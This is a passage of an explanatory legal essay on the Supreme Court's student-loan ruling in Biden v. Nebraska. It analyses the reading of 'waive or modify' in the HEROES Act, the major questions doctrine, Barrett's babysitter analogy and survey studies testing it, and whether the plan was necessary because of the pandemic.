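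Prelogar's concession gave up a good deal, because the HEROES Act covers regulations as well as statutes, and Schroeder had found the duty to repay in a department regulation. Roberts said only that the duty appears nowhere in the Act. If the department had expressly waived that regulation, and its lawyers had defended the waiver, he would have needed another argument. He might have replied that the borrower's signed promise would survive without the regulation, or that Congress would not have hidden so large a power there. Given the notice Cardona actually issued and Prelogar's concession, Roberts was plainly right that the plan did not work as a waiver of the duty to repay.

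A Secretary had already used the HEROES Act to release people from a duty to pay money, by waiving the return of overpaid grants. Roberts minimised this precedent, writing that the waiver "simply held the Government responsible for its own errors" and that a statute already excused students from returning part of the money. But the Department of Education, in its 2024 reissue of the waiver, describes the money as grant funds a student has not earned because he or she withdrew from college, so an overpayment need not involve anyone's mistake. The waiver is therefore closer to debt relief than Roberts allowed, although it helps only students who withdrew because of the emergency, and the Secretary could point to the exact clause that required them to repay.

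The same test bears on the payment pause, whose legality Roberts declined to decide. The pause has a better chance under his reading than Kagan gave it, though his opinion does not guarantee that it would survive. Kagan argued that his reasoning would condemn the pause, since suspending every payment was no more a "minor" change than the plan was, and for many borrowers it was worth much more than $10,000. She would be right if the Secretary could only "modify" provisions, but he can also "waive" them, and the statute has provisions on interest rates and on when repayment begins. A Secretary who stops interest can therefore name the provision he is waiving, which Cardona could not do when he reduced principal.

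### The two verbs together

Kagan's best argument, which Schroeder had also made, is that the two verbs should be read together. To waive a requirement is to eliminate it, and to modify one is to make it "somewhat different" or reduce it. Because Congress used both verbs, she reasoned, the Secretary may lessen a requirement by any amount, from the slightest adjustment to complete removal. She wrote that Congress "would not have written so insane a law" as one that allowed either extreme but nothing in between.

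Suppose, for example, that a borrower has 14 days to reply to a letter. Everyone agrees that in an emergency the Secretary may extend the deadline to 45 days or abolish it. It would be absurd if he could not extend it to two years because that is too big a change to count as a modification.

Roberts called the argument "sleight of hand" but did not really defend the gap. He replied that the plan went beyond even the combined power to waive and modify, because Cardona had not reduced anything in the discharge provisions. They remained in force, and a disabled borrower could still have the whole loan discharged under them. In Roberts's view, Cardona had written a new section of the Higher Education Act.

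This is hard to reconcile with Roberts's own account of "modify" a few paragraphs earlier, where he wrote that the plan had "abolished" the old provisions and left none of the earlier limits on forgiveness in place. Kagan likewise wrote that Cardona had "scratched" the old conditions for the purposes of the new programme. Roberts's later description is the accurate one, and it supports his conclusion better. The plan added a new ground for discharge beside the old ones, and it is hard to describe an addition as either reducing a requirement or removing one.

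Kagan is right that the Secretary can relax a rule as much as he likes if the relief is necessary for one of the Act's purposes, but Roberts is right that adding a new entitlement is different from relaxing a rule. Kagan answered that a Secretary who removes conditions will often need to replace them and "does not have to leave gaping holes". To support this, she needed some sign in the Act that Congress expected replacements.

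### The notice clause

In dissent, Justice Kagan found the power to substitute new terms in the clause that requires the Secretary's Federal Register notice to state the terms that apply "in lieu of" the old rules. The government read this clause as permission to revise the law.

Roberts called the clause on publishing replacement terms "a humdrum reporting requirement" and a "wafer-thin reed" for so large a power. He wrote that it requires the Secretary to report what he has done but does not expand what he may do. Kagan joked that the adjectives were the best part of his answer. She argued that Congress would hardly require the Secretary to publish his replacement terms unless it expected him to have some.

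Roberts accepted that waivers and modifications can include additions, and disputed only their size. He held that new terms fall under the power to modify, so no new term may "distort the fundamental nature of the provision it alters." The clause does not specify how large a replacement term may be, so it cannot resolve that disagreement. Congress had already put the same clause in the law it passed after the September 11 attacks. Lawmakers may have expected Secretaries to write new terms both times, or they may have copied routine drafting.

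The department's 2024 notice, issued after the ruling, shows what uncontroversial replacement terms look like. It waives the written request for a leave of absence but requires the college to record the reason for the waiver. It waives the repayment of unearned grants but requires the college to note the amount in the student's file. For borrowers who had to interrupt their studies, the department also waives the eligibility rules for one kind of deferment and tells loan holders what to do instead. Each new term replaces a waived requirement, and none creates a benefit that the law did not already offer.

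The government had accepted that waiver alone could not produce the plan, because a waiver cannot supply an income test or a sum of $10,000, so the argument came back to "modify". Roberts concluded that the plan relied on "modifications all the way down". *‘Modify’ Means Modify* (2023), by Dechert, a law firm that had filed a brief for 43 senators opposing the plan, likewise treats the critical question as whether the programme could count as "modifying" the existing one.

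### One rule, changed in four ways

The discharge rule for disabled borrowers shows where the two readings differ. It lets the Secretary discharge the loan of a borrower who has become "permanently and totally disabled", meaning unable to do any substantial paid work. Suppose a borrower must also send in a doctor's certificate within 90 days, and a pandemic then closes most clinics. The table gives four changes a Secretary might make and the answer each opinion implies, assuming the relief is necessary to keep borrowers from ending up worse off on their loans.

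| Change to the rule | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower has 180 days to send the certificate | Accepts it as a modification | Accepts it |
| The borrower need not send a certificate | Accepts it as a waiver | Accepts it |
| A disability that will last two years is enough | Unclear | Accepts it |
| Anyone with an income below $125,000 can have up to $10,000 discharged, whether disabled or not | Rejects it | Accepts it |

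No one would have taken the extra 90 days or the missing certificate to the Supreme Court. Allowing discharge for a two-year disability is a harder case. The discharge would still be for people who cannot work, so the change might not distort the fundamental nature of the rule. But it would admit many more borrowers, and the dictionaries the majority cited define modification as a small change. Roberts did not explain how to measure whether a change is small. The case is easy on Kagan's reading, because any easing of the condition falls within the range she allows, from a small adjustment to elimination.

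The last row shows the cancellation plan, without the Pell Grant amount or the higher income cap for couples. The government told the Court that Cardona first waived the parts of the discharge rules that did not fit the new programme, such as the disability requirement, and then modified the rest to bring it into line. Roberts called this an "expansive conception of waiver" and, without quite rejecting it, held that it could not justify the plan, because the plan also added particular sums and an income test.

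That reply leads to an odd result. If Cardona had deleted the words about disability and added nothing, the rule would have let him discharge every loan in full. The dollar amounts and the income test made the plan much smaller, yet Roberts counted them against it. Kagan could fairly ask why a Secretary who may remove a condition entirely may not replace it with another.

The majority's better answer is that disability is the reason for the benefit, whereas a doctor's certificate is something the borrower has to supply and a Secretary can excuse her from supplying. A rule without the disability condition is no longer a disability rule. Earlier waivers mostly respect this distinction. The 2003 waiver for public servants, for example, excused interruptions in their service but not the service itself. Roberts came close to this distinction when he referred to the "fundamental nature" of a provision,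 although he never drew it explicitly. On this understanding, the plan fails because it replaced disability with an income below a set limit as the reason for the benefit. Kagan would reply that the Act draws no such line, and that "any" provision includes the part that gives the reason.

### Was the text enough?

Kagan doubted that the wording had decided the case. She wrote that a court confident of its reading "hits the send button", whereas Roberts added a further part about the plan's significance. Roberts had also written that "[h]owever broad the meaning of 'waive or modify'", the phrase could not authorise so exhaustive a rewriting. Kagan took this to mean that the programme was too large, whatever power Congress had granted.

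Roberts answered that courts often give more than one reason, and that having several is a strength. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined his opinion in full and wrote separately, agreeing that the major questions doctrine reinforced the conclusion but was "not necessary to it".

Roberts did bring the plan's size into his textual argument, however. While defining "modify", he mentioned the 43 million borrowers and the $430 billion, and he borrowed Scalia's remark that Congress was "highly unlikely" to have granted so sweeping a power through so "subtle" a word. Using the numbers there is partly legitimate because "modify" is a word about degree, and Scalia had weighed the 40 per cent of customers in the same way. But the remark about what Congress was likely to do is closer to the major questions doctrine than to an argument about the word's definition.

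The majority's reading of "waive or modify" could also block much smaller programmes. Suppose a Secretary created a $10,000 discharge for 5,000 borrowers whose town had flooded during a declared national emergency. It would cost at most $50 million, and nobody would call that a major question, but it would probably still fail because Congress had not listed that ground for discharge. Kagan warned that the ruling had disabled the Act in this way for future emergencies, and the holding on the text alone gives her more reason for that fear than the cost of the 2022 plan does.

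## What part did the $430 billion play in the ruling?

If a $50 million programme for flood victims would probably have failed on the words "waive or modify" alone, the Court did not need the $430 billion to reach its result. Yet in Part III-B of his opinion, Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, discussing the cancellation plan's cost, its novelty and the sharp disagreement over it. An official interpreting an emergency statute therefore has to work out whether the size of a measure can defeat it even where the wording would not.

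### The power-plant case

The doctrine took its present form a year earlier, in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually read this as the best equipment or practice that an individual plant could adopt. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, it instead treated a shift in electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and sun as a "system". A coal plant could not meet the resulting standard just by running more cleanly.

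The plan never took effect. As FindLaw recounts, the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the Trump administration repealed it three years later, and a federal appeals court threw out the repeal in 2021. The Supreme Court then held, six to three, that the EPA had no power to adopt such a plan.

Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the word "system" could be read that broadly, but held that in some "extraordinary" cases a plausible reading of a statute is not enough. Courts identify these cases by the history and breadth of the power the agency claims, and by its economic and political significance. In such cases the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". The EPA could not, because it had found a power to reshape the country's electricity supply in what Roberts called a "little-used backwater" of the Act.

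Roberts presented the doctrine as a name for something the Court had been doing for decades. These are some of the earlier decisions he and Barrett cited, all of which went against the agency:

| Decision | What the agency claimed | Why the Court doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | The Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco, because nicotine is a "drug" | The agency had told Congress since 1914 that it lacked this power, and Congress had passed separate tobacco laws |
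| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | The EPA could demand greenhouse-gas permits from millions of small sources, including shops, schools and churches | The agency had discovered the power in an old statute, and it reached much of the economy |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could halt evictions nationwide under a power to stop disease spreading | Relations between landlords and tenants are not a health agency's usual business, and no earlier rule came close in size |
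| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | The workplace-safety agency could require large employers to have staff vaccinated or tested | The statute covered safety at work, not public health in general |

Before the student-loan case, the Court had twice refused, over evictions and vaccination, to let an agency rely on general wording to claim a very large power in response to COVID-19.

### Roberts's evidence

The government argued that Congress had deliberately left the Secretary's powers under the HEROES Act vague because it could not foresee the next emergency. Solicitor General Prelogar told the justices that the "whole point" of the Act was that he "can do something". In Part III-B of the Supreme Court's opinion, Roberts replied that the question was who had the authority to do it. He then listed the signs that this was another extraordinary case.

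Roberts first noted that no Secretary had claimed a power of this size under the Act, and that only one earlier use, the 2003 waiver for public servants whose work the emergency had interrupted, had involved loan cancellation. Kagan objected that he had left out the payment pause, which cost the government over $100 billion and helped many more borrowers than the plan would have. The omission is serious because the pause was by far the most important use of the Act, and two administrations had relied on it. But the pause is a better precedent for the plan's scale than for its content, since borrowers still owed all their principal when it ended. Kagan added that earlier measures had been modest because the emergencies were modest, whereas COVID-19 led to over $5 trillion in government relief spending.

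Roberts cited an estimate from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania that the plan would cost taxpayers $469 billion to $519 billion. He called this ten times the economic impact that the Court had found significant in the eviction case. There the justices had used the nearly $50 billion that Congress approved in rental assistance as a rough measure of the eviction ban's impact. He also wrote that the plan's cost amounted to nearly a third of the government's $1.7 trillion in annual discretionary spending.

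That last comparison is loose, because it sets the cost of a programme, spread over many years of lost repayments, against one year's budget. Roberts also chose the highest available estimate. A lower one would not have changed the argument, since even the department's own figure, $379 billion, is more than seven times the number in the eviction case.

Roberts then argued that Cardona was enacting a programme that Congress had chosen not to enact. Congress had considered more than 80 bills on student loans, including loan forgiveness, in 2019 and 2020 alone. He quoted Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat like Biden, who as Speaker of the House had said in July 2021 that the President could postpone or delay repayment but that forgiving debt "has to be an act of Congress".

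The 80 bills are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2003. Some had nothing to do with forgiveness, and bills considered 16 or 17 years later reveal little about the earlier Congress's intent. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a President could cancel student debt. Roberts noted in a footnote that senators had introduced resolutions in 2020 and 2021 calling on the President to do so by executive action. The resolutions never reached a vote, but their sponsors evidently thought he had the power. Pelosi's remark is politically awkward for the government, but it shows only that she read the law as Roberts did.

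Roberts's last sign was the contrast between the uproar over the plan and the near-unanimous vote for the HEROES Act in 2003. Kagan had argued that the Congress of 2003 would surely have let the Secretary give more relief when an emergency did more harm. Roberts replied that he could not believe it would have let him abolish $430 billion in loans "as a pandemic winds down to its end". They are probably both right. Members voting in 2003 were thinking of soldiers, and they would have welcomed generous relief in a disaster but been startled by this plan. However, what they would have said about either case does not settle what the words they passed allow.

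### Do benefits deserve less suspicion than rules?

The government accepted *West Virginia* as the law but argued that it applied only when an agency regulates. The EPA had tried to impose heavy costs on power companies, while Cardona was offering people money. Prelogar said there were "fewer reasons to be concerned" when a measure does not burden anyone's rights.

This argument has some force. Clear limits on official power matter most to people whom officials can order about, and nobody would have had to accept a discharge, which also made it hard to find a plaintiff. Roberts answered that the Constitution gives Congress control of public spending, and that this control would mean little if the executive could give away hundreds of billions of dollars on a doubtful reading of a statute. He also thought that student-debt relief on this scale belonged in the "wheelhouse" of the House and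 Senate Appropriations Committees, which draw up spending bills.

He also cited *King v. Burwell* (2015), in which the Court refused to assume that Congress had left the Internal Revenue Service to decide a question about health-insurance tax credits that affected billions of dollars and millions of people. *King* shows that the doctrine is not confined to regulation, but it is an odd precedent for striking down a benefit. The justices decided the question themselves and ruled that people could have the credits. They did not hold that a large benefit fails unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

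The spending argument is the stronger of the two, and it doesn't depend on *King*. A government that used an emergency statute to forbid something could not make the benefits argument.

### The grocer's clerk and the babysitter

Justice Barrett joined all of Roberts's opinion but wrote separately because she took seriously the complaint that the major questions doctrine is inconsistent with textualism. Textualists hold that judges should give a statute the meaning a reasonable reader would take from its words, whatever the judges think of the result. Kagan had accused the Court's textualists of using the doctrine as a "get-out-of-text-free" card.

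Barrett agreed that the complaint was fair against one version of the major questions doctrine. Courts have long used canons, or rules of thumb for reading statutes. Some only describe how people use language, while others protect a value that judges care about, such as the independence of the states. The strongest of the second kind are clear-statement rules, which can lead a court to reject the better reading of a statute for a worse but tolerable one because Congress did not speak unmistakably. Barrett called this a "clarity tax" on Congress, a phrase from the legal scholar John Manning. She wrote that she would not embrace the major questions doctrine if it were a new rule of this kind.

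Justice Barrett thought the major questions doctrine was an ordinary part of reading a statute in context, which includes common sense about how people delegate authority. She gave the example of a grocer who tells a clerk to "go to the orchard and buy apples for the store". The instruction sets no limit, but if the grocer usually keeps 200 apples in stock, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have been more direct if she had wanted that many.

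Her other example has become the best-known passage in the case. A parent leaves for the weekend, hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might be consistent with the instruction "in a literal sense" but doubted that it fitted any reasonable understanding of what the parent meant.

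Barrett then changed the facts. The parent might have left park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a budget of $2,000. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandparent. Any of these facts could make the trip acceptable even though the parent never mentioned it. Barrett concluded that Congress likewise need not name a measure to authorise it. If the wording and circumstances show that the agency's reading is the best one, the court must adopt it, however important the question.

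Justice Barrett drew her clues from the Court's earlier cases. One is a mismatch between a minor provision and a huge claim of power. An instruction to "pick up dessert," for example, doesn't cover a four-tier wedding cake. Other clues are an agency working outside its field and a power that nobody had noticed for decades. These clues matter because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

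Barrett admitted that some of these clues were missing in the student-loan case, since the Secretary of Education was not operating outside his usual domain. Kagan argued in a footnote that there was no mismatch either, because "waive or modify" was the core of the HEROES Act rather than an obscure part of it. She wrote that she could "practically rest" her case on Barrett's reasoning.

The payment pause makes Barrett's position even harder to defend. Her babysitter has a stronger case if she has taken the children on such trips before, and successive Secretaries had already used the Act to give over $100 billion in relief to nearly everyone with a federal loan. Barrett's examples also involve instructions for ordinary times. The HEROES Act is closer to a parent who says, "If there's an emergency while I'm away, do whatever you think necessary." A babysitter who then spends a lot of money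 may be doing what the parent wanted. Barrett could answer that even this parent would not expect the babysitter to change the mortgage.

### Gorsuch's stricter version

In his *West Virginia* concurrence, which Justice Alito joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch defended the kind of rule that Barrett rejects. He treated the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule, like the one that requires Congress to speak plainly if it wants a law to apply to past conduct. In his view, the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and judges protect that arrangement by refusing to find a major delegation unless Congress clearly made one. E&E News' *Gorsuch wanted climate ruling to hobble Congress* reported that some challengers wanted the Court to bar Congress from delegating such decisions at all, and that Gorsuch endorsed this.

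Suppose a judge thinks that an agency's reading of an emergency statute is somewhat better than its opponents' reading, although Congress never mentioned the measure. Under Gorsuch's approach, the agency loses if the measure is major and the statute is less than clear, but under Barrett's it wins, because the judge has already considered the measure's importance in deciding which reading is better.

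Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches would probably lead to the same result in most cases. Gorsuch also looked at the age and focus of the statute, the agency's past interpretations and the fit between the measure and the agency's expertise, which are largely the clues Barrett uses. Roberts has not chosen between the two approaches. He wrote in *West Virginia* that the doctrine rests both on the separation of powers, Gorsuch's ground, and on a "practical understanding of legislative intent", which is closer to Barrett's. No other justice joined Barrett's concurrence.

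The legal scholar Ronald Levin thinks Barrett's position was unstable from the start because her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* appeared to contradict itself. He wrote *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* for The Regulatory Review after the justices split over the doctrine in the February 2026 case on emergency tariffs. In it, he argues that she was wary of canons that protect values chosen by judges, but that her idea of common sense was flexible enough to justify every earlier major-questions decision. He reads her opinion in the tariff case as a retreat to ordinary statutory interpretation, which leaves her support for the doctrine "nominal at best".

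### Kagan's objections

Kagan called the extra part of Roberts's opinion a "tell", and she also had a deeper objection, which would apply even if Roberts had been entirely confident in his reading of the text.

Congress often delegates in broad terms on purpose, because it lacks the agencies' expertise, cannot revise statutes as fast as circumstances change, and knows it cannot list every measure that might be useful. Kagan asked whether a sufficiently clear HEROES Act would have to mention forgiveness of certain amounts, for borrowers with certain incomes, in pandemics of a certain severity. She also asked whether it would have to cover forbearance and the "10 or 20 or 50" other things a Secretary might need to do. In her view, a court that demands such detail overrules Congress's decision to delegate broadly.

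Lazarus (2024) makes a similar argument about environmental law. Congress chose broad wording because it knew it could not anticipate new problems. After *West Virginia*, it must pass a second statute to get what it thought it had already enacted.

The history of the HEROES Act supports Kagan. Congress had already passed two relief laws that each covered a single crisis, and it wrote the 2003 Act so that the Secretary would not have to wait for a third law. In its report, the House committee referred to waivers "not yet contemplated" and to "unforeseen issues". Kagan warned that under the majority's approach, a court might one day find that the Secretary of Health and Human Services cannot run Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, because the programme's economic impact is enormous.

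Roberts replied that Kagan was trying to reargue *West Virginia*, and quoted her own words from an earlier case, where she had followed a precedent because she could not distinguish it. This is a fair reply about precedent, but it does not explain how Congress should write a law for emergencies it cannot foresee. Barrett came closer to an answer by arguing that the doctrine does not force Congress to use highly specific terms, because context can make its meaning clear. She would presumably answer the Medicare example the same way, since Congress told the Secretary to run Medicare.

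But if context can make a statute's meaning clear, the context of the HEROES Act was unusually favourable to the government. It was an emergency law, Congress had passed it after two narrower ones, and the official using it was the one Congress had chosen. Barrett dealt with the Act itself in a few sentences, relying mostly on Roberts's reading of the verbs. She didn't explain what context would have been enough.

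### What ordinary people think of the babysitter

Barrett's babysitter example is meant to show how reasonable people understand instructions. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) tested this in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* with 500 people in the United States, recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed attention checks. Each participant read the parent's instruction, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend," followed by one of five endings. Participants then said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable).

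Critics, including the law professors Josh Blackman and Ilan Wurman, suggested that parents might answer differently. Tobia and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 445 usable participants, 38 per cent of whom had children.

| What the babysitter did | Called it a violation (first study) | Called it a violation (repeat) | Parents only (repeat) | Reasonableness (first study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
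| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 26% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer with a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 18% | 3.12 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 79% | 3.32 |

Tobia and colleagues give both 85 and 89 per cent for the selfish film rental in the first study, and either figure supports the same conclusion. People thought the instruction had limits, but the limits concerned whose fun the money paid for, and Barrett's amusement-park trip was well within them. Participants were much more troubled by a babysitter who spent nothing, the opposite of what the major questions doctrine would lead one to expect.

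The design has weaknesses. Only about 95 people read each ending in the first study. Every ending closed by saying that the children had fun, which may have nudged participants towards saying that the babysitter had followed the instruction. The main question also invites a literal answer, and Wurman argued that it would be better to ask what an ordinary, reasonable reader would take the instruction to include.

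Tobia and colleagues tried two such questions in the repeat study. When they asked whether the parent had "authorized" the trip, 85 per cent of people said yes, but only 57 per cent said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. The second of these is the nearest of the three questions to what Barrett claimed. Most people still disagreed with her, but by 57 to 43 rather than 92 to 8.

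Wurman had defended the doctrine with a different argument about language, that people find a text less clear when more depends on it. He drew on a philosophers' example about a man called Bob, who says he knows his bank is open on Saturday. The same researchers tested this on another 469 people, telling some of them that Bob would be in serious trouble if he was wrong. The higher stakes lowered the share who agreed that Bob knew from 95 to 86 per cent. But when participants read the bank's notice about its opening hours, the stakes had no detectable effect on whether they found it clear. This was true of all four notices tested, which ranged from plain to vague. A repeat that asked whether the notice was clear to Bob found no effect either.

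Ilya Somin, a law professor who had defended the doctrine as common sense, conceded in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions* that the results were evidence against his view and that he had been wrong to assume that most people shared his intuition. But he thought the story was a poor test, because a babysitter who looks after children alone for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority and presumably the parents' trust. At $20 to $25 an hour she is also expensive, so a few hundred dollars for a hotel and tickets may not change the bill much. Congress has no such trust in agencies, he argued, since the other party may control them after the next election. He called for surveys with a wider range of delegations, including legal ones.

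Somin's points are reasonable, but they weaken Barrett's example as much as the experiment, since the researchers took the example from her. Barrett also asked what a "reasonably informed interpreter" would expect, and such a reader knows that the Constitution puts Congress in charge of legislation. A survey about babysitters cannot test that part of her argument, and Tobia and colleagues accept that their results do not affect constitutional defences of the doctrine. But the more Barrett relies on the Constitution rather than on how people talk, the closer she comes to Gorsuch's reasons, and the harder it is to describe her doctrine as a matter of ordinary language.

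### Did the size decide the case?

People who say the plan lost because it was too big may mean that its size changed the outcome, or only that it made the justices more confident in a reading they had already reached. The majority's official position is the second. Roberts concluded Part III-B by saying that the Act did not authorise the plan even on an ordinary reading, "let alone" with the clarity *West Virginia* requires.

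Roberts did give the plan's size legal weight, however. To defend giving two reasons, he cited a 2010 immigration case in which the Court interpreted a statute and then relied on a presumption as "an additional sufficient basis" for its decision. By that comparison, the major questions doctrine would have defeated the plan even if the wording had left the matter in doubt. A future Secretary who found stronger statutory wording for a plan of this size would still have to show clear authority from Congress.

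Nobody outside the Court can know whether the plan's size changed any justice's mind. Kagan's suspicion that it did is reasonable, since Roberts cited the $430 billion while defining "modify", and the same six justices had formed the majority in *West Virginia*. But a general distrust of ambitious agencies would explain their votes just as well as concern about this plan's cost.

Kagan's example shows what difference the plan's cost makes. She imagined that terrorists set off a radioactive bomb in Chicago and millions of people fled, many of them with student loans. The Secretary then discharged $10,000 for each affected borrower. If half a million people qualified, this would cost at most $5 billion, about a tenth of the figure in the eviction case. A Court that objected only to the size of the 2022 plan might well allow it.

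However, the Chicago plan and the programme for flood victims would both almost certainly fail under the majority's reading of "waive or modify". A Secretary who followed Roberts's opinion would probably offer the Chicago borrowers a payment pause instead, but the Court declined to decide whether the Secretary has the power to do that.

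## Should the case have turned on the emergency instead of the verbs?

Under the majority's reading of "modify", the Secretary could not discharge the Chicago borrowers' debts however badly the bomb had hurt them. The HEROES Act also requires a waiver or modification to be "necessary to ensure" one of the Act's purposes, in this case that an emergency not leave borrowers worse off on their loans. Whether a plan meets that test does depend on the harm. If the Court had struck down the cancellation plan for failing that requirement, it would not have needed to interpret "waive" or "modify".

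The six states also argued this ground. In footnote 6 of the Supreme Court's opinion, Roberts wrote that the decision did not rest on it, but that the Secretary would face "a daunting task" in meeting it. Kagan replied in a footnote that deciding the case that way would have been far better. She thought the plan met the requirement, so she would still have dissented, but a ruling about the evidence would have struck down this plan and left the Act usable.

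### What the Secretary had to show

The Act lets the Secretary act as he "deems necessary" in an emergency, but Congress left "deems" out of the clause that ties his measures to the listed purposes. A court could therefore accept the Secretary's view that an emergency calls for action and still check for itself whether the relief serves those purposes.

Much depends on the meaning of a "worse position financially in relation to" a loan. Suppose a borrower owed $15,000 at 5 per cent interest in March 2020. The payment pause spared her $750 of interest a year, or about $2,100 by the end of 2022, and her balance did not grow. If the phrase refers to what she owes, she was better off than she would have been without the emergency, and no discharge was necessary. Kagan took the phrase to refer to a borrower's ability to repay. In that sense, she may well be worse off if she lost her job in 2020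 and the monthly bill now takes a larger share of her pay.

Kagan's reading makes better sense of the Act. Someone who flees a disaster usually owes what she owed the day before, and Congress wanted to help her because she would find it harder to pay. But this reading still requires comparing the borrower's position with what it would have been without the emergency. Kagan accepted this, writing that relief must not go beyond "alleviating the economic effects of an emergency" on the ability to repay.

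### The evidence and the objections

The department's evidence was a prediction that, without a discharge, borrowers under the income cap would miss payments and default more often because of the pandemic. The Act lets the Secretary rely on such a prediction because he may act to ensure that borrowers "are not placed" in a worse position, and so need not wait until they have defaulted.

Roberts's one specific reason for doubt was that the government had already decided that pausing payments and interest would protect borrowers. Kagan asked how the majority could know that the pause would work as well as a discharge. Her question is fair, since the department was predicting what would happen after the pause ended. But the pause also affected how much harm was left to prevent. A borrower who kept her job had gone nearly three years without a student-loan bill, and could have saved the money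 or paid off other debts. The department had to show that borrowers would be worse off despite that help.

The breadth of the plan was a bigger problem, because 98.5 per cent of borrowers came under the income cap. A small part of so large a group could account for a higher default rate, and the rest would receive $10,000 for a harm they had not suffered. The Act lets the Secretary treat a group alike instead of going case by case, but he still has to justify where he draws its boundary. The plan already depended on each borrower's income in 2020 or 2021, and comparing that with 2019 would have identified many of the people whose earnings had fallen. The comparison would have missed some kinds of harm, such as medical bills, but it would have connected the relief to the pandemic.

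The states went further and denied any "real connection to a national emergency". According to The Bulwark's *Much More Than Student Loans at Stake in Lawsuit*, they argued that many other things affect borrowers' finances, including the President's own fiscal policies and world events. That argument would also rule out relief after a terrorist attack, because nearly all financial trouble has several causes. The Secretary would need to show only that the pandemic had made a difference.

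President Biden's remark that "the pandemic is over", made a few weeks after the announcement, was politically damaging, but it is weak evidence about necessity. The declared emergency lasted until 10 April 2023, when Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it, and people can struggle with debts long after the event that caused the trouble. The Court's official summary originally described the Secretary as acting as the pandemic "came to its end", and a later correction replaced those words with the President's remark.

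The plan as drafted would probably have failed on this ground, because so little connected the relief to the people the pandemic had hurt. But the decision would have been closer than Roberts's footnote implies. Judges usually give some weight to an agency's factual findings, and the majority did not discuss the department's in any detail.

### Was the emergency an excuse?

A plan can fit an emergency poorly because officials were careless or because the emergency was a pretext. In *Brief of Jed Handelsman Shugerman as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondents*, Jed Shugerman (2023) argued that the emergency was a pretext for cancelling student debt. Shugerman, a law professor who studies the history of presidential power, supports student-debt relief as a policy, but he sided with the challengers as an amicus, an outsider who offers the court arguments.

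In his account, the administration wanted to fix long-term problems in how Americans pay for college. The Higher Education Act was the right law for that, but it required negotiation and public comment, so officials cited COVID-19 to avoid the delay. He pointed out that the department had not tried to show even a correlation between the pandemic and the borrowers who would get relief.

Shugerman also thought the plan was too narrow in a way that cast doubt on its pandemic rationale. The department had first meant to include FFELs held by private lenders, but dropped them in late September 2022. The change excluded about 800,000 borrowers and reduced the relief for another 1.5 million. Legal experts told reporters that the likely aim was to stop the lenders from suing. He argued that a department concerned with pandemic harm would have saved money by lowering the income cap or focusing on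 borrowers whom COVID-19 had hurt.

He had some precedent for asking courts to look behind an official reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, writing that courts need not accept "contrived reasons". In the 2022 vaccination case, the justices objected that a workplace-safety rule covered lifeguards and landscapers, who faced little special risk at work.

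Shugerman used these cases to build what he calls an "emergency question doctrine", which would apply when the executive relies on an emergency provision. Judges would not defer to the government's reading of an open-ended clause. They would infer Congress's purpose from the whole statute and its history, then ask whether the measure fits the emergency. They would not demand a clear statement from Congress, because emergencies are unpredictable and Congress has to write emergency laws in open terms.

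Shugerman (2025), in *The Major Questions Doctrine, Post-Chevron*, explains how his approach differs from Roberts's using Justice Scalia's line that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Shugerman agrees that a minor clause should not yield an enormous power. But he objects that the Court now refuses "elephant holes" as well, so that Congress must name each large measure in advance and can no longer grant a deliberately broad power. He thinks the plan should have lost because it fit the emergency poorly instead.

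At oral argument, Justice Kavanaugh quoted Shugerman's description of the plan as "a case study in abuse of executive emergency powers" and asked how the Court should see its own role. None of the opinions took up the proposal. Shugerman had also hoped to persuade the liberal justices. He told BU Today that they would remember ruling that Trump had misused emergencies and would feel unable to excuse Biden (*Biden’s Legal Strategy Could Result in Supreme Court Scuttling His Student Loan*), but all three dissented.

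The evidence about motive is the weaker half of his case. Biden had promised as a candidate to cancel $10,000 per person, which suggests he would have wanted the plan anyway. But presidents often use a crisis to do something they already favoured, and the measure may still be a reasonable response to that crisis. A defence of the plan in Lawfare, a website on national-security law, makes this point, warning against assuming that an emergency action is unlawful because it has "echoes of an administration's policy goals". It also notes that Biden offered a smaller, one-time cancellation, whereas Senator Elizabeth Warren had wanted to cancel $50,000 per student.

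The evidence about fit is much better. *Lawfare* responds that Biden had targeted "one subset of borrowers (those with lower incomes)", but that is hard to reconcile with an income cap that nearly all borrowers met. Still, the Court did not need a new doctrine to consider fit, because the HEROES Act already requires relief to be necessary because of the emergency. Shugerman's test would add more under a law such as the Insurrection Act, one of his own examples, which does not define an insurrection.

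His method could also narrow the HEROES Act too much. He found the Act's purpose partly in its opening findings, which are about military service, and said that the Secretary could extend relief to other emergencies by analogy. A judge who gave the findings more weight than the definitions could limit the Act to service members, even though Congress expressly included civilians in disaster areas.

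### Other views of the emergency

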